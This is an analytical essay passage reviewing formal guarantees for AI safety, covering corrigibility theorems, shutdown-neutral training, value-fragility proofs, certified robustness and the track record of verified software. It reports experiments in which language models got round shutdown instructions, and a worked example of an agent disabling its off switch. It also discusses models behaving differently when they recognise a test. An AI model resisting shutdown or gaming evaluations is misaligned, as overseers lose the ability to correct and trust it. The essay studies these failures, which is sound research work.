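4. Caution is a penalty of up to 1 for side effects, which the agent estimates by comparing a set of other measures with what they would be if it did nothing.
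5. Task usefulness lies between −B and B.

The agent maximises a weighted sum of the five heads. The weights must differ enough that no gain in usefulness can outweigh a breach of the safety heads. For example, if B is 1 and the smallest possible side-effect penalty is 0.1, weights of 72, 42, 41, 40 and 1 satisfy the paper's conditions. An agent that acts without approval then loses 144 points on the first head. It can gain at most 124 points elsewhere, with 82 on truthfulness, 40 on caution, 2 on the task and none on keeping the switch working.

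The exact theorem covers a single round. An agent that maximises this sum always waits for approval when it can, no matter how irrational the person is. In the off-switch game, by contrast, the robot waits only because the person's decision is informative.

The theorem passes the test of substituting a bad agent. If we reverse the task head, the agent still waits, as it should, since the point is to keep control of agents with bad goals. If we reverse the deference head, it never waits, so the result depends on what that head rewards. But as in the toy example in the first section, the designer writes the desired behaviour into the score, and an agent that maximises the score behaves that way. The proof assumes that the heads measure what their names suggest and that the agent maximises their sum.

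The person's decision matters again once the agent has asked for approval. Suppose the only action the agent can propose would disable the off switch, and the person approves it by mistake. The agent earns 72 for waiting and loses at most 82 on switch access and caution, which is still better than the −72 for switching itself off. So it asks, receives approval and disables the switch. Nayebi lists an unchanging chance of successful shutdown as one of the theorem's conclusions. That conclusion needs another premise, either that nobody ever approves such an action or that the effects of approved actions don't count in the same round.

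Nayebi also proves that a corrigible agent can leave people worse off on average. To show that this agent does not, the paper assumes "vigilance", meaning that the person refuses every proposal whose expected value, given all they have seen and heard, is lower than that of switching the agent off. Someone who approves hundreds of commands a day is unlikely to manage that.

A silent agent gets full marks from the truthfulness head because it has said nothing false. With the weights above, a false statement loses the agent 82 points and the task can earn it at most 2, so the agent won't say anything that has more than about a 2.4% chance of being false, however useful it might be.

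### What the error terms allow

Nobody expects a developer to build the heads perfectly, so Nayebi also proves a version with errors. For one round, the probability that the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or causes a side effect is at most

C × (planning error + 4 × model error).

The planning error is how far the agent's policy falls short of the best one. The model error is the largest gap, over all possible histories, between the learned total score and the correct one. C depends on the weights and is 0.575 for the weights above. If the learned deference head is off by 0.01 in one history and everything else is perfect, the total score is off by 0.72, and the bound is 0.575 × 4 × 0.72, or about 1.66. No probability can exceed 1, so this bound gives no information. A bound of 1% would require the deference head to be accurate to about 0.00006 in every history. The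 agent may fail far less often than the bound permits, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

The abstract describes the heads as learned to a small mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem limits the worst error. Developers can estimate an average from a test set, but they can't use one to find the worst error over every possible history. An agent that optimises a faulty score may also seek out the histories where the score is most wrong.

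The theorem for several rounds has a stricter condition. The agent maximises a discounted sum, in which each round counts γ times as much as the one before. Nayebi requires three safety margins, all computed from the weights, to exceed 2M × γ/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the first four weights plus B times the fifth.

1. The smallest margin is less than the fourth weight.
2. M is more than four times the fourth weight, because the first three weights are all larger.
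3. So γ/(1 − γ) must be below 1/8, and γ below 1/9.

Whatever the weights, the theorem therefore covers only agents with γ below 1/9, which value the next round less than a ninth as much as the present one. With the weights above, the limit is 1/197. But developers who want an agent to plan usually set γ close to 1.

An example shows why the condition is needed. Suppose that γ is 0.9, ten rounds remain, a person is about to switch the agent off for good, and a switched-off agent scores nothing. The agent loses at most 310 points across all five heads by breaking the switch, but gains about 397 from nine more rounds of waiting for approval. It therefore breaks the switch, because staying on lets it keep collecting the reward for deference.

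Even for short-sighted agents, the bounds weaken quickly. The failure bound is proportional to the error and grows exponentially with the number of rounds. If γ is 0.1, ten rounds multiply the error by more than a billion. A second bound concerns a "control meter" that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (none). Over ten rounds, the upper bound on the probability of passing any given level is above 95%. The third result guarantees a net benefit to people if the agent's worst expected usefulness, as long as it behaves safely, is at least B. But B is also the maximum, so the condition can hold only with equality, and the formula then requires the error to be zero.

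Nayebi also considers agents whose goals an attacker has rewritten. No program can decide for every such agent whether it will ever violate corrigibility. The paper claims that an efficient randomised check is possible over a limited number of steps, and it defines a safe agent as one with exactly zero probability of a violation in those steps. Random trials can estimate that probability, but they can't guarantee that it is zero. For example, an agent that misbehaves only after one particular message of 100 random bits would almost certainly pass a billion trials.

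In an online discussion of the paper, a reader doubted that strict priorities work for an agent that maximises expectations, because such an agent is never quite certain that it has satisfied its first goal and so in practice would attend to nothing else. Nayebi answered that the first four heads test only the agent's next step, and that only the task head covers later steps. The reader then agreed that the formalism achieves what people want, but said the challenge was to get an actual AI that is suitably short-sighted about the first four heads.

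An agent that chose every move by those one-step tests would defer whatever its γ. But the agent in the multi-round theorem maximises a discounted sum of all five heads, so the theorem doesn't describe the agent in Nayebi's answer. Neither the theorem nor the answer explains how to train an agent that chooses by those tests.

The paper's claims about practice have become more modest. Nayebi's 2025 preprint called the work the "first implementable framework for corrigibility" and named a measurable stand-in for each head in current language models. For deference, it was the probability the model gives to a token that ends its output. That probability measures how readily a model stops writing, not whether an agent with access to a server would let someone switch it off. The published version drops these stand-ins, says the results are not "a turn-key solution for current LLMs", and leaves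 methods for learning the heads to future work.

### An assumption that trainers can aim for

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed an approach whose main assumption is easier to test. It responds to a theorem of his, described in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), about agents that meet six conditions. The conditions include having transitive preferences and caring about tampering with a shutdown button only because of its consequences. Such an agent will reliably prevent anyone from pressing the button if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button pressed.

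Thorstad objects that a request to shut down would change what a well-meaning agent expects, because the request is evidence that continuing is dangerous. The off-switch game uses the same reasoning, which fails for Carey's robot with the sign error because no request can persuade that robot to shut down.

Thornley proposes removing the preference that causes the trouble. The agent should prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. It may prefer three coins to two in a five-step episode, but it should have no preference between either of those and a two-step episode with one coin. This lack of preference can't be indifference, because an agent indifferent between the short episode and each of the long ones would, by transitivity, also be indifferent between three coins and two. The agent's preferences must therefore be incomplete, which violates the first of von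 Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues (2026) turned this condition into a training target. Their agents move around small grids, collect coins and can press a button that delays the end of the episode. The training reward discourages an agent from choosing the same length again and again. The researchers then measure two things:

- Neutrality is −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l), summed over the possible lengths l. With two lengths, it is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one.
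- Usefulness compares the coins that the agent collects with the most it could have collected in an episode of the same length.

Thorstad reports that the trained agents came close to the maximum on both. So real but very simple agents can approximately meet the assumption, and anyone who can run them can check this by counting. The result doesn't show that the agents are obedient, because a perfectly neutral agent choosing between two episode lengths still delays its own shutdown half the time. The hope is that an agent with no preference for a longer episode won't make any effort to get one.

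Thorstad's main complaint is that neutral agents can collect far fewer coins than ordinary ones. Suppose that a short episode allows 1 coin and a long one 100. An ordinary agent takes the long one and collects 100, while a neutral agent chooses each length half the time and averages 50.5. The neutral agent still gets a perfect score for usefulness, because the measure compares each episode only with others of the same length. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of this. Whether the loss is acceptable depends partly on how strongly agents resist shutdown without such training.

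The evidence from language models is mixed. In an experiment Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting another problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over everything else reduced its rate to 2%. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the prompt explained how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions.

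*ShutdownMod* (October 2026) converts records of agents' ordinary work into shutdown tests and applies them to seven newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. It also analyses the reasons models give for not complying, such as that the task comes first. The paper raises the concern that models may recognise a test and behave differently in it. That would also undermine the check for Thornley's agents.

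### How to audit an assumption

Readers can examine the assumptions of any guarantee in the same way. They first list every assumption, including those hidden in definitions, such as the limit on γ, and write each as a claim about a particular agent or person. For each claim, they name someone who could check it and an observation that would show it is false. Then they suppose the claim is slightly false and recompute the conclusion. The table does this for the theorems above.

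| Assumption | Who could check it, and how | What happens if it is slightly false |
|---|---|---|
| The person judges proposals correctly (off-switch game) | The operator, by mixing in proposals with known outcomes and counting mistakes | The value of deferring falls from 6 to 6 − 10e, and the robot stops deferring at e = 0.4, or at 0.01 if it is 99% sure |
| The robot's reward function has no sign error (Carey's game) | Engineers, by inserting such errors on purpose and seeing whether the robot still obeys | If the chance of an error is q, the average result is 1.5 − 25.5q, which is negative once q exceeds about 6% |
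| The learned heads are accurate in every history (Nayebi) | Testers can find errors but can't show that there are none | With the weights above, an error of 0.01 in the deference head makes the bound useless |
| γ is below 1/9 (Nayebi, several rounds) | The developer, by reading the training code, if the agent has such a number | The theorem no longer applies |
| The agent has no preference between episode lengths (Thornley) | Anyone who can run the agent many times and count its choices | An agent that picks the longer episode 55% of the time still scores 0.99 for neutrality |

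The last column matters most when the conclusion changes abruptly. In the off-switch game, a small rise in human error normally reduces the value achieved only slightly, but at the threshold the robot stops deferring to the human entirely. An average error rate of 8% is reassuring if the robot is 80% sure of its actions, but not if it is 95% sure. The operator therefore has to measure the person's error rate and the robot's confidence together.

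If nobody can check an assumption, the author may be able to replace it with a narrower, checkable one. Carey, for example, suggests asking for a small verified module. Checks on people have to take place under working conditions. A reviewer who misjudges 5% of proposals when given 20 a day may misjudge 30% when given 2,000. A robot that is 80% sure it is right would defer to the reviewer in the first case and override them in the second.

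## How much does a small error in the formal goal cost?

No formal goal will exactly match what people want, so a guarantee has to hold despite some error. How well it holds depends on the kind of error bound the author has proved. Let f(s) be the true value of a state s, and let g(s) be the value that the formal goal, or proxy, gives it, with both between 0 and 1.

Suppose that g is within d of f on every state, which is called a uniform bound. Let t be the truly best state and s the state with the highest g, which the agent chooses. Then

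f(s) ≥ g(s) − d ≥ g(t) − d ≥ f(t) − 2d.

The two outer steps use the bound, and the middle one holds because the agent chose s over t. The agent therefore loses at most 2d. If d is 0.03 and the best state is worth 0.90, the agent gets at least 0.84.

Suppose instead that g is exactly right on 99% of states and gives its top score to the remaining 1%, which are all disasters. The average error is at most 0.01, which is lower than 0.03. But an agent that samples N random states and picks the highest-scoring one will pick a disaster whenever the sample includes one. This happens with probability 1 − 0.99ᴺ, which is about 10% for 10 states, 63% for 100 and 99.3% for 500.

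A stronger search therefore makes this agent worse, as it did for the maximiser in the first section's toy example. Under the uniform bound, a stronger search does not cause this harm, because the proof of the 2d limit does not depend on how many states the agent examined. The limit is the same for 500 states as for 500 billion.

### Average error in language models

Developers of language models usually know only the average size of the error. In Best-of-N, a common method, a language model writes N answers, a reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that Best-of-N's answers can get worse once N passes a threshold, even if the reward model's squared error is small on average over the answers the language model normally gives. On a set of school maths problems, accuracy rose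 and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's scores stayed high.

They also prove a limit on every method that works from such scores. In the worst case, the loss is at least

¼ · √(C × average squared error),

where C measures how rare the good answers are. If the model gives the one good answer 1% of the time, C is 100. With an average squared error of 0.01, no method can then guarantee a loss below 0.25. Huang and colleagues' own method penalises straying from the model's usual answers. It comes close to the best possible guarantee and does not deteriorate as N grows.

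Even a uniform bound is useful only if 2d is small compared with what the agent could achieve. Suppose an agent can collect a prize worth 100 once every 1,000 steps, or 0.1 per step on average. If the proxy also gives it 5 per step for standing next to the prize, it will stand there forever. The bound allows a loss of 2d, or 10 per step, which is far more than the 0.1 the agent could earn, even though an error of 5 is small compared with the prize. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves a result of this kind for proxies that even slightly reward an intermediate step toward the goal.

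### The fragility theorems

In 2009 the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that human value is "fragile", meaning that a powerful optimiser with a slightly altered version of our values would produce a world we consider worthless. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) turn this claim into theorems in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function g passes some test of similarity to the human value function f, then release it to optimise the world.

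An optimiser here is anything that shifts probability towards states with high g as its power k increases, until nearly all the probability lies on states where g is close to its maximum. One example multiplies each state's starting probability by e^(k·g) and rescales. Cross and colleagues call g catastrophic if every optimiser, from every starting point, eventually drives the expected human value to its minimum. They call g η-catastrophic if the expected value ends up at or below some level η. They then ask which tests a catastrophic g can pass in each of three frameworks.

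When there are finitely many states, the test requires g to differ from f on at most a share β of them. If people consider no state perfect (worth 1) and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic g can pass exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. The proof changes f's value at just one state. In the paper's example, an agent controls two railway switches, and two trains crash if both turn.

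| Switches | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

If the four states start out equally likely, the optimiser above causes a crash 25% of the time at k = 0, 70% at k = 10 and over 99% at k = 50. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, and a test would have to rule out even a single mistake among them.

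Perfect states raise the minimum error for a catastrophic g, but a smaller error can still do harm, because the definition requires every optimiser to end badly. If 50 of 1,000 states are worth 1, and people assign at least three different values, a catastrophic g has to downgrade all 50 and promote the worst state, so it must be wrong on at least 5.1% of states. A g that only promotes the worst state to 1 is wrong on 0.1% of states and leaves a 51-way tie at the top. The optimiser above then ends in the worst state about 2% of the time, and one that breaks ties badly always ends there. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that a g can do harm without meeting their definition.

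**In a continuous world**, states are points in a box with any number of dimensions, and both value functions are continuous and range from 0 to 1. The test requires the share of sampled states where g and f differ by more than α to be less than β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic g can pass however small α and β are. They build g by slightly flattening the extremes of f and adding a spike that reaches 1 at the state people like least. The spike can be so thin that the test almost never samples it.

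The result depends on β being greater than zero. If g were within α of f everywhere, the agent would lose at most 2α. The result also requires that spikes can be arbitrarily steep. Suppose neither function can change by more than 2 per unit of distance. At the worst state, g is 1 and f is 0, and the gap between them can shrink by at most 4 per unit. With α = 0.1, the disagreement must then extend at least 0.225 in every direction that stays inside the box. In one dimension, that is over a fifth of the world, and a test with evenly spread samples and β = 0.2 would detect it. In ten dimensions, the affected region can be less than a billionth of the world. So a limit on steepness makes the test work in principle, but the number of samples needed soon becomes impractical as the number of dimensions grows.

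**The right attributes with the wrong weights.** In the last framework, people care about a list of attributes, and training ensures that the agent's objective also increases with each one. Only the trade-offs between them may differ. Suppose a restaurant can achieve any non-negative amounts of customer satisfaction a and meals served b with a + b ≤ 10. Its owner values 2a + b, but the agent maximises a + 2b. The agent chooses a = 0 and b = 10, which is worth 10 to the owner, while a = 10 and b = 0 would have been worth 20.

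The agent never wastes anything, so it always ends on the frontier, where more of one attribute means less of another. The lowest value on this frontier is 10, so the agent can't do worse than that. Cross and colleagues prove that, for any bounded set of possible outcomes, an η-catastrophic g of this type exists exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to people. How much people can lose therefore depends on the shape of what is physically possible. If one outcome were best on every attribute, the weights wouldn't matter. The agent could reach the worst possible outcome only if that outcome were on the frontier, which Cross and colleagues consider possible but not very natural.

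### Leaving something out, and ways to keep value

An earlier paper, *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), studies proxies that omit attributes altogether. In its example, the designers of a system that recommends content care about the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but they measure only revenue and engagement. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. Suppose the values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a total of 16. As the system shifts resources to the two measured attributes, the total can rise to 20, when all four are 5. It then falls to about 14, when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are zero. An evaluation done while the total was still rising would have shown the proxy working well.

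Under the general theorem, optimizing any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes value below any level we name, provided two conditions hold. First, moving the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or bad. Second, an omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. In the example, the loss is limited because diversity can't usefully fall below zero.

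Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to preserve value. If the robot holds every omitted attribute constant, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. But the robot then has to protect things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, people can keep replacing the proxy with one based on whatever matters most at the time. This works if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to keep up. It also requires a robot that lets people change its goal, which is the corrigibility discussed in the previous section.

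Another option is to limit the search. Cross and colleagues suggest quantilisers, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantiliser picks at random from, say, the top-scoring 10% of actions instead of taking the best. If 1% of all actions are disasters, at most a tenth of the top 10% are, so the risk of picking one is at most 10%, however many actions the quantiliser searches. This makes the average bound useful again, but a 10% risk of disaster is still far too high for most purposes, and a quantiliser gives up some value even when the proxy is perfect.

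The fragility theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show that training produces them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call the spiked function "not particularly natural". Their model has no assumptions about what training tends to produce, which we would need to estimate how likely such a function is. Huang and colleagues' maths experiments are better evidence that ordinary errors matter, because nobody designed those reward models to fail, though the failures were wrong answers rather than catastrophes.

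### Certified robustness: a uniform bound for real networks

Researchers have proved uniform statements about real neural networks in at least one area, image classification. An attacker can often make a classifier mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for anyone to notice. Most early defences failed once somebody devised a better attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the label, whatever method the attacker uses. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends this work as a way out of the cycle of attack and defence.

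In randomised smoothing, the system makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, asks an ordinary classifier to label them all, and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far the picture can then move without a change of label. With two possible labels, the distance is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

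where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the probability of the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and the winning label has a probability of 90%, R is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

The proof works because a small change to the picture shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the old and new clouds largely overlap. Cohen and colleagues work out which classifier would lose the most votes from a given shift, and show that even this one keeps a majority for shifts smaller than R. They assume nothing about the network, so the method works for very large ones. The system can only estimate p by sampling, so the certificate has a small, known chance of being wrong.

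A distance of 1 means changing one pixel by the full 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. In 2019, Cohen and colleagues' classifier was both correct and certified for distance 1 on 37% of test pictures from ImageNet, which has 1,000 categories.

The certificate guarantees that g doesn't change near a picture. To conclude that g is also correct there, we need two more premises, either of which can be false: the label is correct for the picture itself, and people would give the same label to everything within the certified distance.

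Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, attacked the first premise. They searched for changes that look natural to people but are large when measured pixel by pixel, such as smoothly lightening or darkening parts of a picture without shifting its colours. They required noisy copies of the altered picture to receive the same wrong label, so that the system would issue a certificate for it. One smoothed classifier labelled an altered picture of a black swan as a hook and certified the label with a large radius. The certificate was true, since the classifier would also have labelled every picture within that radius a hook. The altered picture lay outside the region certified around the original.

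Ghiasi and colleagues write that their altered pictures received larger certified distances on average than natural ones. Their figures support this for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories. At a noise level of 0.5, the altered pictures averaged 0.65 and the natural ones 0.47. On ImageNet, the claim holds only at the lowest noise level, where the altered pictures averaged 0.31 and the natural ones 0.30. At a noise level of 0.5, the altered pictures averaged 0.38 and the natural ones 0.61. A user could therefore treat a small certified distance as a warning sign in some settings but not in others.

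The second premise fails when a small change in pixels alters what a picture shows. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes how people relabeled pictures that had been changed in this way. One certified classifier agreed with the new labels only 63% of the time. Its certified stability, which was meant to be a strength, caused the mistakes.

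Both failures arise because distance in pixels doesn't measure how similar pictures look to people, which is an example of the earlier problem with distances and units. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) adds an example that works like the bad-agent test. A classifier that gives the same label a probability of 75% for every picture gets a certificate everywhere, although it is usually wrong. Researchers avoid this in their own tests by reporting certified accuracy, the share of pictures whose label is both certified and correct. Calculating it requires the correct labels, which the user of a deployed system doesn't have. Certified accuracy is also an average over test pictures, even though the guarantee around each certified picture is uniform.

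### Where certified training stands

Certified training builds networks that are easier to prove things about. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled one approach to 2 billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. In their networks, the outputs can never change by more than the picture does, so a clear lead for one label gives a certified distance directly, without sampling. On ImageNet, their best model for distance 1 labelled 41.0% of ordinary pictures correctly and had a certified accuracy of 22.4%. For a distance of about 0.14, the figures were 57.0% and 41.2%. Smoothing has improved too. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than the standard version and certification nearly ten times as fast.

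Other methods allow every pixel to change by a small amount and mostly use much smaller networks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses a standard seven-layer network and small images. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reached a certified accuracy of 64.4% on CIFAR-10 when each pixel could change by up to 2 levels out of 255, and 35.1% when each could change by up to 8.

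De Palma also compared a certified network with one trained only to resist known attacks. With changes of up to 2 levels, the second network did better in every test that didn't involve proof. It correctly labelled 88.2% of ordinary pictures and 73.3% of pictures under a strong standard attack, compared with 81.6% and 70.7% for the certified network. But the verifier, which had up to ten minutes per picture, could certify only 1.2% of a sample of the second network's labels, compared with 64.4% for the certified network. A missing certificate is therefore weak evidence that a network is fragile, because the verifier may have run out of time. A developer who wants the proof has to accept more mistakes on ordinary pictures.

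## When have formal guarantees carried over to practice, and when have they not?

Certified image classifiers are a recent example of proofs about systems that people run. Engineers have a longer record of such proofs for compilers, microprocessors, security protocols and error-correcting codes. Some of those guarantees have held up through decades of use, and others failed under close examination.

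### Can anyone prove a program correct?

In 1979, when there were few examples to go on, Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that proofs could not do for software what they do for mathematics. Mathematicians come to believe a theorem as colleagues read its proof, simplify it, teach it and use the result, which tends to expose a false theorem. A proof that a program meets its specification is long and dull, so nobody gives it that scrutiny. Real specifications are also full of special cases, and every change to the program calls for a new proof.

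The philosopher James Fetzer raised a different objection in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988). We can prove things about an algorithm because it is abstract, but a running program is a physical process. We can prove that a result follows if the machine behaves as described, but we have to observe the machine to find out whether it does. Ten computer scientists signed an angry letter to the journal, but Fetzer's point that such proofs are conditional was close to what Smith had written three years earlier, and few people would now dispute it.

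Proof assistants have answered part of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis's 1979 objection that proofs about programs don't get enough scrutiny from readers. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proof about the messaging protocol Signal. Lean's kernel checks those lines, so nobody has to read them. But people still have to read the specifications and descriptions of the processor that the proof rests on, which run to about 26,000 lines, or 0.4% of the proof's length.

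### An assumption that everyone shared

In 1978 Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol that lets two computers on a network confirm each other's identity. Each user has a public key, with which anyone can encrypt a message that only that user can read. If Alice wants to talk to Bob, they exchange three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a fresh random number, encrypted for Bob.
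2. Bob returns her number along with a random number of his own, encrypted for Alice.
3. Alice sends Bob's number back, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have read Alice's number and only Alice could have read Bob's, so each seems to have good evidence of who the other is. In 1989 Michael Burrows, Martín Abadi and Needham analysed the protocol in a formal logic of belief and derived that both sides end up believing the two numbers are secrets they share.

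Gavin Lowe published an attack in 1995. Suppose Alice starts a session with Mallory, a legitimate but dishonest user of the network. Mallory decrypts her first message and re-encrypts it for Bob, who thinks it came from Alice. Bob's reply is encrypted for Alice, so Mallory can't read it, but he can pass it on to her. Alice takes it for Mallory's reply, decrypts it and sends Bob's number to Mallory. Mallory now has both numbers and can finish the exchange with Bob in Alice's name. If Bob is a bank, Mallory can give it instructions about Alice's account.

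The derivation contained no mistake. Burrows, Abadi and Needham had written that they did not try to deal with untrustworthy participants. The assumption that participants are trustworthy is reasonable inside one organisation but false on an open network, so the failure was in the fourth link, between a theorem's assumptions and the real people involved. The assumption had gone unchallenged for 17 years, although the protocol has only three messages. Lowe fixed the protocol by having Bob put his name in the second message, so that Alice notices that it didn't come from Mallory. A year later, he described the original protocol, with a dishonest participant included, to a model checker, and the program found the attack by searching the states that this small model could reach.

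Promoters of the VIPER microprocessor presented it as a chip with a proof that it conformed to its specification, but only part of that proof had been done. Engineers at a British defence research establishment designed the chip in the 1980s for systems in which a fault could kill people. They described it at several levels, from what each instruction should do down to the logic gates, and meant to show that each level matched the one above. Avra Cohn, at Cambridge, used a proof assistant to verify the step between the top two levels and worked on part of the next. The engineers relied largely on simulation for the lower levels.

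Charter Technologies, which had licensed the design, sued the Ministry of Defence in 1991 and argued that such claims had misled it. The company went into liquidation before a court could hear the case. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie, who documented the affair, had predicted with colleagues in 1987 that a court would one day have to consider what counts as a proof. The second link, between the formal statement and the prose, failed because the prose described the whole chip, while the machine-checked proof covered only the upper levels of its design. The dispute didn't depend on any chip having miscalculated. Cohn had warned in print that such a proof relates two descriptions and cannot cover the physical device or its designers' intentions.

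### Bugs around a verified core

Later projects verified working code, which others could then try to break. For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months looking for bugs in three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers so that the service survives if one crashes. The protocols that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to implement.

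"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in the "shim layer", the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Five of these involved communication, three the disk and three resource limits. Verdi's shim, for example, treated the result of one operating system call as a client's whole request, although the call may return only part of it. When saving its state, the shim also truncated the old copy before it had safely written the new one, so a crash between the two steps could lose data. Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang.

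One crash in Verdi happened in code generated from a verified definition. A function that lists missing entries calls itself once per entry, and when a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the machine running the function ran out of the memory it sets aside for such calls. The proof didn't rule this out because it was about a mathematical function, which uses no memory.

Two bugs were in specifications. In Chapar, a test program was supposed to check that a photo was available whenever the post announcing it was, but it actually checked that the post was available whenever the post was, which is always true. In IronFleet, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that a server would carry out duplicated requests twice, and the modified code still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that their definition of correctness did not include carrying out each request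 exactly once, and they added a comment to the code saying so.

The remaining three bugs were in IronFleet's verification tools. The package included incompatible files that made its theorem prover crash at startup. Because of another bug, the build tool failed to detect the crash and reported success, so it would accept any program, even one with a false assertion.

Fonseca and colleagues used these lessons to build a set of tests that detects 13 of the 16 bugs. Some of the tests deliberately damage the program and check whether the proof still succeeds, which is the bad-agent test applied to software. They also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are larger, do more and have far more users. But all four had protocol bugs, and a long search of the verified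 systems found no protocol bugs.

Compilers give a similar result. CompCert translates C programs into machine instructions, and its developers proved that the translation preserves what the program does. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported testing 11 compilers with randomly generated programs and finding more than 325 bugs, 11 of them in CompCert. None of the CompCert bugs were in its verified optimisation passes, where other compilers often produced wrong code, even after about six years of processor time spent on testing. One bug arose because the formal description of the processor left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction, so CompCert could produce an invalid instruction. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected it, which made the failure visible.

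In 2026, ten AI agents wrote and verified lean-zip, a file compression program. One of its main theorems states that compressing and then decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original data. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that a programmer removed the theorems and documentation, to hide that the code had been verified, and had Anthropic's Claude attack it. Claude ran over 105 million trials with malformed input in about 19 hours. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found two faults elsewhere.

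One fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum exceeds the largest number the machine can represent and wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserves only 23 bytes and may then write far more. A 156-byte file can trigger this. The other fault was in the archive header parser, which no theorem covered. When a header gave a size of several exabytes, the parser tried to reserve that much memory without checking the size, and crashed.

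The headline figure from the trials is weaker evidence about the theorem than it appears, because the trials looked for crashes and memory errors. Lean's rules prevent most memory errors even in programs about which nothing has been proved. The theorem concerns recovering the original data after compression. It would also hold for a "compressor" that returned every file unchanged, so users need other evidence that lean-zip makes files smaller and that other programs can read its output.

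### The dispute over libcrux

The company Cryspen promoted its cryptographic library Libcrux as formally verified. In November 2025 the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda reported that one version of the library produced different keys from the same secret seed on two kinds of ARM computer. Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of 'High-Assurance' Cryptography* traces the fault to an unverified fallback for processors that lack a certain instruction. The post adds four findings from February 2026. In one, a message counter silently returned to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, after which the library would reuse numbers that it must use only once, and an attacker could use this to recover messages.

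Cryspen's chief research scientist replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026). He acknowledged two bugs in unverified code, one of them his own, in a part that his test machines never ran. He wrote that nobody had yet found a bug in the verified code. As further evidence, he cited HACL*, an older library that Firefox and Linux use. In nine years, its developers had twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users had found bugs in the unverified code, which was about 1,800 lines, compared with 135,000 generated from verified sources.

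His critics answered with three errors from the proofs and specifications. The clearest one, in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, concerns rounding. The encryption standard ML-KEM shortens numbers between 0 and 3,328 to d bits and later expands them again. To expand x, one multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. A program can do the rounding by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder:

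- correct: (3329·x + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ
- libcrux's specification: (3329·x + 1664) / 2ᵈ

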